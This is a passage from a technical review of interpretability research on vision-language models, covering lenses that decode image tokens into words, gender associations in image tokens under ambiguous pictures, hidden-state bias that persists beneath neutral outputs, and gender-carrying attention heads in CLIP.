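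Averaged over all models and layers, GPT-5 judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. Results from the two older lenses also varied more between models. With EmbeddingLens, fewer than 20% of tokens were interpretable in the models built on Qwen2, compared with 34 to 62% at the input of those built on OLMo. With the logit lens, the OLMo models started below 25% and reached 60 to 80% in late layers, as though the image only gradually turned into language. With LatentLens, nearly all nine models stayed between 60 and 85% across layers. Some of LatentLens's advantage may come from the repaired word fragments, since GPT-5 saw whole words from LatentLens but single vocabulary entries from the other two.

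The tuned lens improves on the logit lens by fitting an extra linear map for each layer, so that the decoded state predicts the model's final output. Krojer and colleagues trained these maps on about 1.15 million image tokens, but this did not close the gap. The table gives the share of interpretable tokens for four of their models.

| Vision encoder and language model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
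|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| SigLIP with Qwen2-7B | 74.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| CLIP with OLMo-7B | 72.3% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| SigLIP with LLaMA3-8B | 62.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% |

A likely reason is that the tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final output at image positions, and nothing in training requires that output to name what the patch shows.

The DINOv2 result is surprising because this encoder learned from images alone, yet a connector could still map its features to states that resemble relevant words. A single-matrix connector also worked about as well as the usual three-layer network. The vision and language spaces must therefore share enough structure for a simple map to align them.

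The share varied more among existing VLMs. It was 86% for Molmo-7B-D, 78% for Molmo-72B and 55 to 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33 to 35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Results from a later lens suggest that LLaVA-NeXT-34B's low share does not mean its image tokens are less word-like.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for the attention heads that models use to transcribe printed words. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages destroyed this ability. Each head multiplies the states it attends to by a fixed matrix, so they added up the matrices of these heads, applied the sum to image tokens and read the result with the logit lens. A patch of sky decoded to "cloud", although the heads had been chosen for reading text. With the same GPT-5 judge, this "verbalization lens" scored 40.5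 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, and about the same on Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B. LatentLens's low score on LLaVA-NeXT-34B was therefore largely a failure of the lens, much as the low scores of the older lenses had been.

### Early image tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens also records which layer each matching caption word came from. In the model that combines OLMo with SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of image tokens at the input came from layer 8, not from the earliest layers as one would expect. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches for image tokens at every layer came from layer 16. All six existing VLMs also showed a jump from the input to later text layers, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap.

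Their explanation is that the vision encoder and connector have already done the kind of work that early language-model layers do for text. The cosine similarity between a word's state and its embedding is often below 0.4 by layer 4. For image tokens, it often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers, so image tokens seem to need less processing.

The length of image tokens could also explain some of this stability. The same update from a layer turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding (0, 10) to (10, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding it to (1000, 0) turns it by about half a degree. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* by shrinking image tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed the tokens much more, and the model understood images less well. Their length therefore seems to protect image tokens from processing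 that would harm them.

Fan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that image tokens entered at a later layer. Its average benchmark score was 52.7 originally, 53.3 with image tokens entering at layer 5, and 51.3 at layer 10. The model does not need its first few layers to process images, as the Mid-Layer Leap would suggest.

Building connectors to imitate middle-layer text may not improve a model. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, computed a connector directly, by matching the mean and spread of image features to those of text vectors, and then trained the full model as usual. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with CLIP, matching the input embeddings gave 102.3% of the score of a conventionally trained connector, while matching hidden states gave 101.9% at layer 4 and 101.4% at layer 8. But a random connector reached 100.2%, so later training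 must have compensated for most of the differences between connectors, and the experiment could hardly have revealed an advantage for the middle layers.

### Every image token has a nearest neighbour

LatentLens returns five words for any vector, even one with no information about the image, so the share of interpretable tokens needs a baseline. Krojer and colleagues provide one by testing a connector after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, when the judge rated 11.7% of tokens interpretable. The share was 71.3% at the end of training, so the judge's leniency can't explain the main result.

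In a second control, they trained a connector on a task that required only the answer "top" or "bottom" to a question about an object's location. The share fell from 72.3% to about 38%, and none of the nearest neighbours matched those of the captioning model. The words that still passed were mostly generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A score in the thirties may therefore be weak evidence that a lens has identified the content of particular patches. It would help to know how often the judge accepts words retrieved for a different photograph, since "white" or "background" would fit many scenes.

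Fan and colleagues, using the same procedure as EmbeddingLens, estimate that about 40% of image tokens are nearly the same for every image. Two groups of these tokens had "igh" and "jav" as their nearest vocabulary entries. Removing the largest group, about 30% of all image tokens, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. When Feucht and colleagues ran LatentLens on Qwen3-VL-8B, they found that some of the closest matches in the middle layers were blank spaces. They had to search 32 neighbours to collect five usable words.

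The results also depend on how closely a word must match the image. Fan and colleagues found that about 2% of image tokens inside an object's bounding box retrieved its exact COCO label at the input, and 10% did after layer 7. Part of the contrast with LatentLens comes from using a different lens, but requiring an exact name is also much stricter than accepting a related word. Between 65 and 75% of the relevant words that LatentLens found were concrete. The rest described an associated idea or something elsewhere in the picture.

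### How the captions limit the description

LatentLens cannot return a word that its captions lack. Visual Genome mostly describes everyday scenes, so LatentLens might label a microscope image "bubbles" even if the model represents it as cells. Krojer and colleagues expect weaker results on specialised scientific images and on non-Western cultural contexts. Nouns make up 45 to 50% of the matches, perhaps because the captions name many objects.

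Even for ordinary photographs, the limit of 20 contexts per vocabulary entry can affect which word ranks first. In a small test, GPT-4o rewrote the captions around the matching words, and the versions closest to the image token were kept. This raised the similarity for 17 of 20 tokens, and in 7 cases a different word became the best match. One description changed from "the sign reads dried beef king" to "the placard shows assorted meats". The patch presumably has something to do with meat, but neither caption is evidence of what a sign says.

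In text-only models, the choice of corpus can greatly affect a lens's reading. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares lenses fitted on English text with lenses fitted on Chinese text. Given a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, one lens returned "London" and the other returned the city's Chinese name for the same hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B. Across 80 prompts, the top words differed in 80% of cases at layer 21 and 62% at layer 29. But at layer 29 the two lenses relied mainly on the same underlying feature in 70% of cases, so different words did not always mean different content. LatentLens isn't fitted this way, but its captions also determine which words it can return, so a match with an English word is weak evidence that the model represents an image in English.

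Changing the connector can also change the words. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one with a different random seed, they found almost the same share of interpretable tokens, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest neighbours stayed the same. Most of the replacements had similar meanings, so the general topic is more trustworthy than the particular word.

### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

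When a reviewer asked how they knew that the words influenced the model's behaviour, Krojer and colleagues answered that they didn't know. They had tried deleting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens and comparing the captions, but some models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. The question still matters for methods that build on LatentLens, including the gender score in Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*.

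Their caption scores show that a model can have interpretable image tokens and still write poor captions. The models with DINOv2 had image tokens about as interpretable as the others, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the models with CLIP or SigLIP. A token can resemble the word "building" but lack the details that an accurate caption needs.

Feucht and colleagues supplied a causal test for their own lens. They inverted its matrix, after discarding the weakest dimensions, to obtain a vector v for each concept. They then replaced one concept with another in every image token a, at every layer:

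λ = (a · v_old) / |v_old|²

a′ = a − λ v_old + αλ v_new

The first subtraction is an ordinary projection. The last term adds the new concept in proportion to how much of the old one the token contained, so tokens without the old concept barely change. Replacing "ant" with "iPod" in Qwen3-VL-2B made the model describe an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a green plant stem. Replacing "tractor" with "revolver" in Qwen3-VL-8B produced a description of a revolver modified to look like a classic car, because the wheels and licence plate were still represented in other directions.

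On 256 ImageNet pictures, these vectors changed captions more effectively than vectors taken directly from the unembedding matrix. The edit worked best with α above 1, but in an earlier sweep a value of 10 also damaged unrelated parts of the caption. The Qwen3-VL models therefore use at least some of the information that the verbalization lens reads. The same may not be true of LatentLens, which compares whole vectors, so a close match may depend on dimensions that don't affect the caption.

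## Gender associations in images where gender cannot be seen

Some pictures of people give no clear sign of gender, such as a worker in full protective gear or a nurse seen from behind. Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied such pictures by comparing image tokens only with gendered words. In the middle layers of four VLMs, tokens from pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers were closer to female words than to male ones. Yet the models usually described these people in neutral terms, and mostly answered "male" when a prompt made them choose a gender. Editing the middle layers changed these answers, which is good evidence that the models use the gender information there. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also claim that later layers suppress the female signal, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

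### Scoring an image token

Their measure is LALS, the Latent Association Leaning Score. It borrows the lens of Krojer and colleagues but limits the possible matches to a list of 21 female terms, such as "woman", "she" and "actress", and 21 male terms, such as "man", "his" and "hero". For each image token, LALS takes the 20 nearest reference words, counts each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and averages them:

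LALS = (female neighbours − male neighbours) / 20

A token with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. A token with only male neighbours scores −1.

Most patches of a picture show walls, tools or sky, so an average over all tokens would be close to zero even if the person's patches had a clear gender leaning. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore average only the 5% of tokens with the largest scores in either direction (30 tokens in a 600-token image). They chose this share using pictures of people whose gender was visible. On Qwen2-VL, LALS predicted the visible gender best when they kept 5 to 7% of tokens, and the main results looked similar when they kept 3 to 15%.

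Keeping only the strongest tokens exaggerates the size of a score. If a coin toss decided whether each neighbour was female or male, about 4% of tokens would still reach +0.5 or −0.5. The average over an image should stay near zero, because positive and negative scores would be equally common. Real neighbours are less independent than coin tosses, since a token close to "woman" is probably also close to "lady" and "girls". The sign of an image's score is therefore more informative than its size, and an average over many images is more reliable than a single score.

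One control used scenes with and without people. An empty kitchen scored near zero. The score became male when a man was added and female when a woman was added, with the change concentrated on the tokens over the added figure. A construction site gave the same result, so the setting alone did not explain the score. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also shuffled the gender labels as a baseline with no real gender information, and compared LALS with a supervised probe. The correlation with the probe was 0.52, so each measure accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the other.

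These controls support LALS as a rough measure of gender in pictures where gender is visible. A positive score is harder to interpret when gender is not visible. The model may have inferred that the nurse in a picture is a woman, or its token for a nurse may be close to "woman" because the two words often appear together in text. In the second case, the score could reflect an association between nursing and women without any inference about the person in the picture, so a "male" answer would not contradict it.

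### Neutral descriptions and male guesses

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate more than 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations. They showed the pictures to four small open models from 2024 and early 2025 (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B). Each model first described the person freely and then had to choose between "male" and "female".

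The table gives the results for four occupations in which most US workers are women. The ranges cover the four models.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Neutral descriptions | "Male" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 65–100% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 63–100% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 73–100% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 92–100% | 12–40% |

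Three of the four models described every picture in these four rows neutrally. When forced to choose a gender, all four called nearly every hairdresser male, so they were not guessing from the workforce's gender balance. Makeup artists were among the few exceptions. For male-stereotyped occupations, the models almost always answered "male", except for pilots, for whom the share was 58 to 88%.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues present forced choice as a probe, not a realistic use of the models. Forced choice rules out the best answer, which is that the picture doesn't show the person's gender. The prompt may also contribute to the male majority, for example if a model prefers whichever option comes first. Swapping the options, or asking the same question about a blank image, would measure that contribution.

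The pictures may contribute too. Image generators asked for "a human" draw men disproportionately often, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues mention, so some of the supposedly ambiguous figures could have a build that looks male. This could push every occupation somewhat towards "male", though it wouldn't explain why makeup artists mostly came out as female.

### Three patterns across the layers

To compare these answers with the image tokens, Marin-Llobet and colleagues computed LALS at each layer, using 25 pictures per occupation for each model. They sorted the occupations by combining the sign of LALS in the middle layers with the majority answer under forced choice, pooled over the four models. They treated normalised scores within 15% of zero as neutral.

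For firefighters, construction workers and similar occupations, the score was male from the start and in most cases became more male towards the end, and the answers were also male. Nurses and makeup artists had a female score from early on, which rose to between +50 and +80% about three quarters of the way through the model. It then fell but stayed clearly female, and the majority answer was "female". Florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers reached only +25 to +40% in the middle layers. Their scores dropped sharply towards the final layer, in several cases below zero, and the majority answer was "male".

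The rule did not always follow the workforce statistics. Cleaners had male scores and male answers although most of them are women.

In all four models, the female score rose and then fell late, but to different degrees. In LLaVA, it fell towards zero without becoming male. InternVL2.5 had the steepest late fall and also answered "male" for nearly every picture in most occupations.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret these curves as an asymmetric filter that lets male signal through and removes female signal. They point out that no occupation had a male score in the middle layers and a female majority answer. However, very few occupations had a female majority answer at all, so this is weak evidence of a filter.

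Pooling also hides differences between models. Preschool teachers count as a case where the scores were female but the answers male, because about 53% of the pooled answers were male. But in two of the four models most answers were "female", so there was no conflict in those models.

A simpler process could produce all three patterns. Suppose that pictures of nurses, florists and firefighters score +0.6, +0.3 and −0.4 in the middle layers, and that the late layers shift every image token towards male words by 0.4. The scores become +0.2, −0.1 and −0.8, so nurses still score as female, florists now score as male, and firefighters score as more male than before. Such a shift is plausible because late image tokens share a large text component, as Saini and colleagues found, and this component may happen to lie closer to the male reference words. Scoring empty scenes at every layer would help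 distinguish a common shift from a filter that acts only on female signal.

### What changes the score

Marin-Llobet and colleagues next looked for the source of the associations. In one test, they changed only the colour of a single garment in the picture. On Qwen2-VL at layer 8, a pink hat roughly halved the male score of construction workers. The female score of nurses was more than twice as high with pink scrubs as with blue ones. They also tried seven colours of scrubs, ordered by how feminine people consider them, and compared each with grey.

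Changing a colour can affect a model for reasons unrelated to gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that shifting the hue of an image, masking an object or blurring the background can change measured gender bias in VLMs. The ordered set of colours is useful here because a general reaction to unusual clothing wouldn't follow the colours' cultural associations. But the test measured LALS, so it doesn't show whether a pink hat would change the model's answer.

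A second test compared the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B with its base version, again using 25 pictures per occupation. The base version had the same patterns, though its late decline was milder. Instruction tuning therefore didn't create the decline, but it may have strengthened it.

In the third test, the instruction-tuned model received only the name of an occupation. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female score of the text tokens rose in the late layers instead of falling. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late fall is specific to images and that the associations come from the vision encoder, not the language model.

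The first conclusion fits the result better than the second. The language model is trained to predict the next word only at text positions, so image and text tokens could easily develop differently in its late layers. Attributing the associations to the vision encoder would require measuring them before the language model processes the image tokens, or combining the same language model with different encoders. The text-only result suggests that the language model has female associations of its own.

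Finally, they repeated the experiment with 10 photographs per condition. The layer curves for photographs and generated pictures correlated at 0.90 for construction workers (p = 0.006) and 0.64 for nurses (p = 0.122). The nurse photographs also included doctors, since both wear scrubs.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the weaker result for nurses to the small number of photographs. But both p-values match a correlation over seven data points, presumably seven layers, so the small number of layers also limits the test's power. A correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, so it would not change if every photograph scored 0.2 lower. The replication is reassuring for construction workers and inconclusive for nurses, and it doesn't cover florists, hairdressers or preschool teachers, for whom the scores and answers diverged.

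### Removing and adding a gender direction

The layer curves are correlational, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues edited the image tokens in two ways to see whether the answers changed.

In the first experiment, they averaged the text embeddings of the female terms, subtracted the average for the male terms and scaled the result to unit length. They then projected this direction out of every image token at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the layer where the female score peaked. They did not directly edit the text tokens or the other layers. The experiment covered seven occupations with 20 pictures each.

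| Occupation | "Female" before the edit | "Female" after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% (13 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| Preschool teacher | 60% (12 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Librarian | 50% (10 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Pilot | 45% (9 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| Firefighter | 0% (0 of 20) | 0% (0 of 20) |

The edit also lowered LALS at layer 16 by 60 to 90% for nurses, preschool teachers, librarians and florists. This shows that the edit worked as intended inside the model. But a large drop was likely anyway because both the score and the direction come from gendered words, so the change in the answers is the more important result.

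Removing the gender direction made the model answer "male" more often, although one might expect a model without gender information to answer "male" and "female" about equally often. The image tokens had apparently been supplying some evidence for "female", and without it the model relied more on its default answer, "male". Projecting out gender would therefore be a poor way to reduce bias in these answers, even though the name sounds neutral.

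The result for pilots doesn't fully fit this explanation. Male-stereotyped occupations did not develop a female score in the middle layers, so removing gender information from pictures of pilots should have left the answers unchanged or made them more female. Instead, the model answered "female" for three fewer pictures of pilots, compared with two fewer for librarians. Differences this small may be noise, or the edit may push answers towards "male" regardless of the picture. Projecting out a random direction of the same kind would help to rule out the second possibility, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a random control only for their second experiment.

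The direction in that experiment was the average image-token state for pictures of visibly female people minus the average for visibly male people, scaled to unit length. The experiment added this direction to the image tokens at different strengths, in early, middle or late layers. It used 30 pictures from each of three occupations with female scores and mostly male answers.

Adding the direction in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100% at the highest strengths. On LLaVA-v1.6, the share reached about 97% at a moderate strength, and the model's output began to degrade at higher strengths. Adding a random vector of the same length in the same places changed the share by only a few percentage points, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift.

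The experiments show that the middle-layer image tokens can affect the answer in the expected direction. The second experiment is more convincing because it has a random control and a much larger effect. But it shows less than the first about how the model normally processes images, because a strong enough edit can produce a state that no real picture would. A direction built from images of visibly female people may also represent long hair or typical clothing, which are visible evidence of gender, and not only an association between gender and occupation.

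Neither edit makes the answers fairer. The first strengthens the male default, and the second replaces it with a female one. When a picture doesn't show gender, answering "female" every time is no better supported than answering "male" every time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge this and don't call the method debiasing. They also caution that the samples are small and that they tested the projection on one model at one layer and the addition on only two of the four models.

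### Whether late layers suppress the female signal

If the late fall in LALS causes the male answers, the late changes to the image tokens must reach the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. But any information that attention heads copied there before the fall stays there, even if the image tokens change later.

The states of the image tokens after the final layer cannot affect the answer, because no attention head follows. If a florist's score falls below zero only there, the change cannot explain why the model answers "male".

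The same is approximately true of several layers before the last one, at least in other models. In *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the image tokens and estimated how much of that change reaches the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens changed more sharply after layer 24, while their estimated influence on the last prompt token kept falling. Qwen3-VL had the same pattern. A large change in late image tokens therefore does not mean that the change affects the answer.

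Luo and colleagues then froze the image tokens after layer 24, so later text positions could still read them, but only in their layer-24 form. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 0.8 points on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, and 1.0 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. It gained 0.5 on POPE and 0.1 on a science benchmark. No score for Qwen3-VL-8B changed by more than 0.3 points.

Other studies removed the image tokens completely. *HiDrop* (2026) found almost no performance loss on LLaVA-1.5-7B when it discarded all of them after layer 24, but a severe loss when it discarded them in early or middle layers. *VisiPruner* (2025) discarded them from layer 26, and GQA accuracy changed from 61.95% to 61.91%.

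These results come from ordinary questions with correct answers. When a model guesses about an ambiguous picture, the possible answers may be closer in probability, so a small influence from late layers could matter more. The female score in the Qwen models also peaks around layers 12 to 16, and it may begin to decline while information is still moving from the image to the text positions. The evidence against a causal role is therefore strongest for the last few layers.

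Marin-Llobet and colleagues' own experiment also suggests this. Adding the female direction to image tokens in late layers did not change the answers. They warn against reading too much into this, because hidden states are several times longer in late layers than in middle ones, so the same added vector changes them proportionally less. A fair comparison would scale the added vector to the length of the hidden states at each layer. If the answers still didn't change, the late image tokens would be an unlikely source of the male default.

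A simpler explanation requires no suppression. Some female evidence reaches the text positions from the middle layers, but the model starts with a strong preference for "male", and the evidence is often too weak to overcome it. This would explain why removing the evidence made "female" rarer and adding more made it common in the two experiments. The late fall in LALS could then be a side effect of how image tokens develop once the answer no longer depends on them.

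Freezing the image tokens at layer 16 would test the two accounts directly. The share of "female" answers should rise if the later changes suppress them, and stay about the same if the simpler account is right. Tracking the scores for "male" and "female" at the last prompt token through the layers would also show where the preference for "male" appears. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces activations layer by layer to look for the source of gender bias in both the vision encoder and the language model.

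The choice of token position can change the result even in a text-only model. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) compared bias in the hidden states of recommender models with bias in their outputs. For gender, the measure of agreement between the two was −0.244 when the states were averaged over the words that indicated gender, 0.064 at the last prompt token, and 0.181 when they were averaged over the whole prompt. A disagreement between image tokens and answers may therefore partly reflect which token positions the researchers chose.

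Marin-Llobet and colleagues also note that every LALS score depends on the lens they borrowed, and that they haven't tested whether a different lens would produce the same layer curves. They are most concerned about early layers, where such lenses tend to be less reliable. The supervised probe and the projection experiment don't depend on this lens, but neither establishes the shape of the late decline.

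### Neutral wording and encoded associations in text models

The weaker claim is that a model can write neutral text while its hidden states keep a gender association. This claim doesn't depend on what happens in the late layers, and research on text-only models also supports it.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three language models openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and collected 60 continuations for each profession. Another model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral, using only explicit signs such as pronouns. The score for a profession was

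bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

They then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17. To see whether the hidden states had changed as much, they measured each profession's position along a gender direction at the last token of the prompt. Fine-tuning narrowed the spread between professions, but the spread was still larger than along random directions. For diseases and other control topics, it was about the same as along random directions. The order of the professions changed little, and the fine-tuned model's hidden states still predicted which professions the original model had treated as more female or more male.

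Projection changed the output as well. Removing the gender direction from every token at every layer lowered the polarization of the original model's continuations from 0.44 to 0.08. Polarization measures how much professions differ from one another:

polarization = average of |bias − μ| / (1 + |μ|), where μ is the average bias

If the biases for "nurse" and "electrician" are +0.9 and −0.9, the average bias μ is 0 and polarization is 0.9. If both become −0.9, polarization is 0, so a model that calls everyone male would score as unpolarized. Marin-Llobet and colleagues' projection moved answers toward male, so a fall in polarization alone doesn't show that an edit made the text neutral or balanced. One would also need the average bias.

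Bouchouchi and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model to describe people as they would have been described in the 1950s, and the stereotypes returned. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, because following the instruction requires knowing the period's stereotypes. A test on bedtime stories is more worrying, because it showed that neutral output on one task was a poor guide to output on another. The fine-tuned model was less biased than before in short continuations and in reading exercises for language learners, but its stories were about as biased as they had been.

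*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) examines race in mortgage approval. Gemma-3-12B judged 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The approval rates were 27.13% and 27.27%, but the average difference between the hidden states of the pairs grew through most of the model. Adding a multiple of this difference in middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with White-associated names into denials.

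Steering in late layers had little effect, as in the image study. Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from a late layer and added it at layer 24, where the decision was sensitive to steering. This changed the decisions, so the late states still contained relevant information. The same experiment could be run on the late image tokens of a VLM.

Their control is weaker than the one in the image study. As a placebo, they used differences between names associated with the same race. These vectors had much less effect, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number produced a weaker intervention. The location of the sensitive layers also varied between models, coming later in Qwen2.5-14B. Steering gave no reliable result in Llama-3.1-8B.

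*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) found that some debiasing methods reduced bias in a model's output while increasing it in the hidden states.

Text that avoids words such as "she" and "man" can also convey gender to a reader. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 descriptions of physical features, such as "short hair" or "a defined jawline". They asked 304 people in the US how likely someone would be to use each description for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated a given description for only one of these groups, to avoid direct comparisons.

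For 53% of the descriptions, the association with one gender was significantly stronger than with the others. Among descriptions that people had suggested, a stronger association with women usually meant a weaker one with men (r = −0.61), but among those taken from novels the correlation was weakly positive (r = 0.27). The 53% therefore depends partly on how Wan and colleagues assembled their list. A high share of gender-neutral descriptions from a VLM, like the 100% that three of the models reached for hairdressers, shows only that the model avoided explicit gender terms.

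### When software uses the vectors directly

Associations in image tokens may matter most when the model produces no text. An image search engine or screening tool can compare the model's vectors directly, and training the model to write neutral descriptions wouldn't necessarily change those comparisons.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They assembled a gallery of pictures of people whose gender was visible and found the nearest gallery pictures for each ambiguous image. About 70 to 80% of the nearest pictures showed women for florists and preschool teachers, but almost none did for construction workers. The search results were closer to the middle-layer scores than to the forced-choice answers.

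They consider this result preliminary for two reasons. The vectors all point in similar directions, so the differences in distance are small and may be unreliable even after a correction. The gallery also showed women mainly in indoor service settings and men mainly in outdoor physical work, so a picture of a florist may have matched the women because of its shop setting. A gallery with men and women in the same settings would separate the effect of gender from that of setting.

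## Attention heads that carry gender in CLIP

In the versions of CLIP built on a vision transformer, the vector for an image is a sum that includes a separate term for each attention head. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used this to look for the heads behind errors such as labelling female doctors as nurses. They found one head with a large effect, and an earlier study had found the same head using different images. Removing that head raises accuracy on doctors but lowers it on nurses. The same search largely failed for age.

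### One term for each head

The decomposition comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. CLIP's encoder processes one extra position alongside the image patches, the class token, and its final state becomes the image vector. Like other hidden states, this state is a running sum of a starting value and the outputs of all the layers. A matrix P then converts it to the space that images share with text. Because P is linear, it can act on each term separately:

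image vector = P(start) + Σ P(attention output of each layer) + Σ P(feedforward output of each layer)

A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, so ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 384 head terms. A normalisation step before P complicates this slightly, but its scale is known after each run and can be included in P. Each term has as many coordinates as a text vector, so a researcher can compare the two directly. If two heads contribute (2, 0) and (1, 1), and a text vector is (1, 0), the heads add 2 and 1 to the image's dot product with that text.

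This decomposition measures only direct effects. A head in layer 10 can also change what later heads do, and the decomposition attributes that influence to the later heads.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to see which terms matter. Replacing all the feedforward terms in ViT-L/14 with their averages over ImageNet lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, so most of the direct effect comes from the 64 heads in those four layers.

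### How TextSpan labels a head

The labelling algorithm TextSpan starts with 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For a given head, it computes the dot product of every description with the head's output for every image, and picks the description whose dot products vary most between images. It then projects that description's direction out of the head's outputs and all the other descriptions, and repeats.

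Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the candidates are "woman" at (1, 0), "lady" at (0.8, 0.6) and "office" at (0, 1). The variances of the outputs along these candidates are 9, 6.12 and 1, so TextSpan picks "woman". After TextSpan projects out "woman", "lady" becomes (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.36, and "office" still has a variance of 1. TextSpan therefore picks "office" next, although "lady" had the second-highest variance at the start.

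Sixty descriptions per head captured most of the information needed for CLIP to classify ImageNet images. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along the directions of its descriptions, replaced everything else with averages, and still got 72.77% accuracy. Some heads had a clear theme, such as shapes (one head's top descriptions were an arch, a triangle and an oval), colours, numbers or places. Many had no obvious theme, perhaps because the pool of descriptions lacked the right one or because several heads work together.

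For head 2 in layer 21, or L21H2 (counting from zero), the top two descriptions were "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". The head may distinguish women from men, but it could also get these labels by distinguishing pictures with people from pictures without, since many ImageNet pictures contain no people. "An image with dogs" was also among its top five.

Gandelsman and colleagues also showed that labels can guide an edit. On Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, they ablated the heads they judged from the descriptions to represent location. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% after ablating the best of five random sets of ten heads. In the larger ViT-H/14, it rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

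### Selecting candidate gender heads

Yasser and colleagues studied an open reimplementation of ViT-L/14, trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. They tested it on 25,416 FACET images from 42 occupations, leaving out ten classes, such as patient and student, that the model tended to predict too often.

Each concept was represented by the average of the vectors of five short texts. For "female", these were "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". Male, non-binary, three age groups and every occupation were represented in the same way. These concept directions come directly from CLIP's text encoder, so they don't require training a classifier on labelled images, which is the usual method.

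For each head and occupation, Yasser and colleagues averaged the head's output over all images of that occupation and computed its cosine similarity with the demographic and occupation vectors. A head became a candidate if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation:

- its strongest demographic similarity exceeded the second-strongest by more than τ_gap, so it responded to one group in particular
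- its similarity with the occupation exceeded τ_occ, so it had some relevance to the task.

Both thresholds use absolute values. They don't require the head to distinguish between men and women in the same occupation, because the average combines the two. A head that correctly represents most nurses in the dataset as women could pass. The ablation is therefore needed to show whether CLIP uses the head's gender information to guess an occupation.

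To label the heads, Yasser and colleagues added the 42 occupation vectors and 6 demographic vectors to TextSpan's set of descriptions and ran TextSpan on the FACET images. It then selected the top 20 texts for each head from about 3,500 candidates, including the gender texts. A gender label is more informative on FACET than on ImageNet because FACET images show people.

### Measuring bias with Cramér's V

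Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are associated, in this case a person's perceived gender and the occupation that CLIP predicts. It compares the observed count O in each cell of a table with the count E expected if gender made no difference:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, where E = row total × column total / N

V = √(χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1)))

N is the number of images, G the number of gender groups and K the number of predicted occupations. V is 0 if both groups get the same mix of predictions and 1 if the prediction reveals the group completely.

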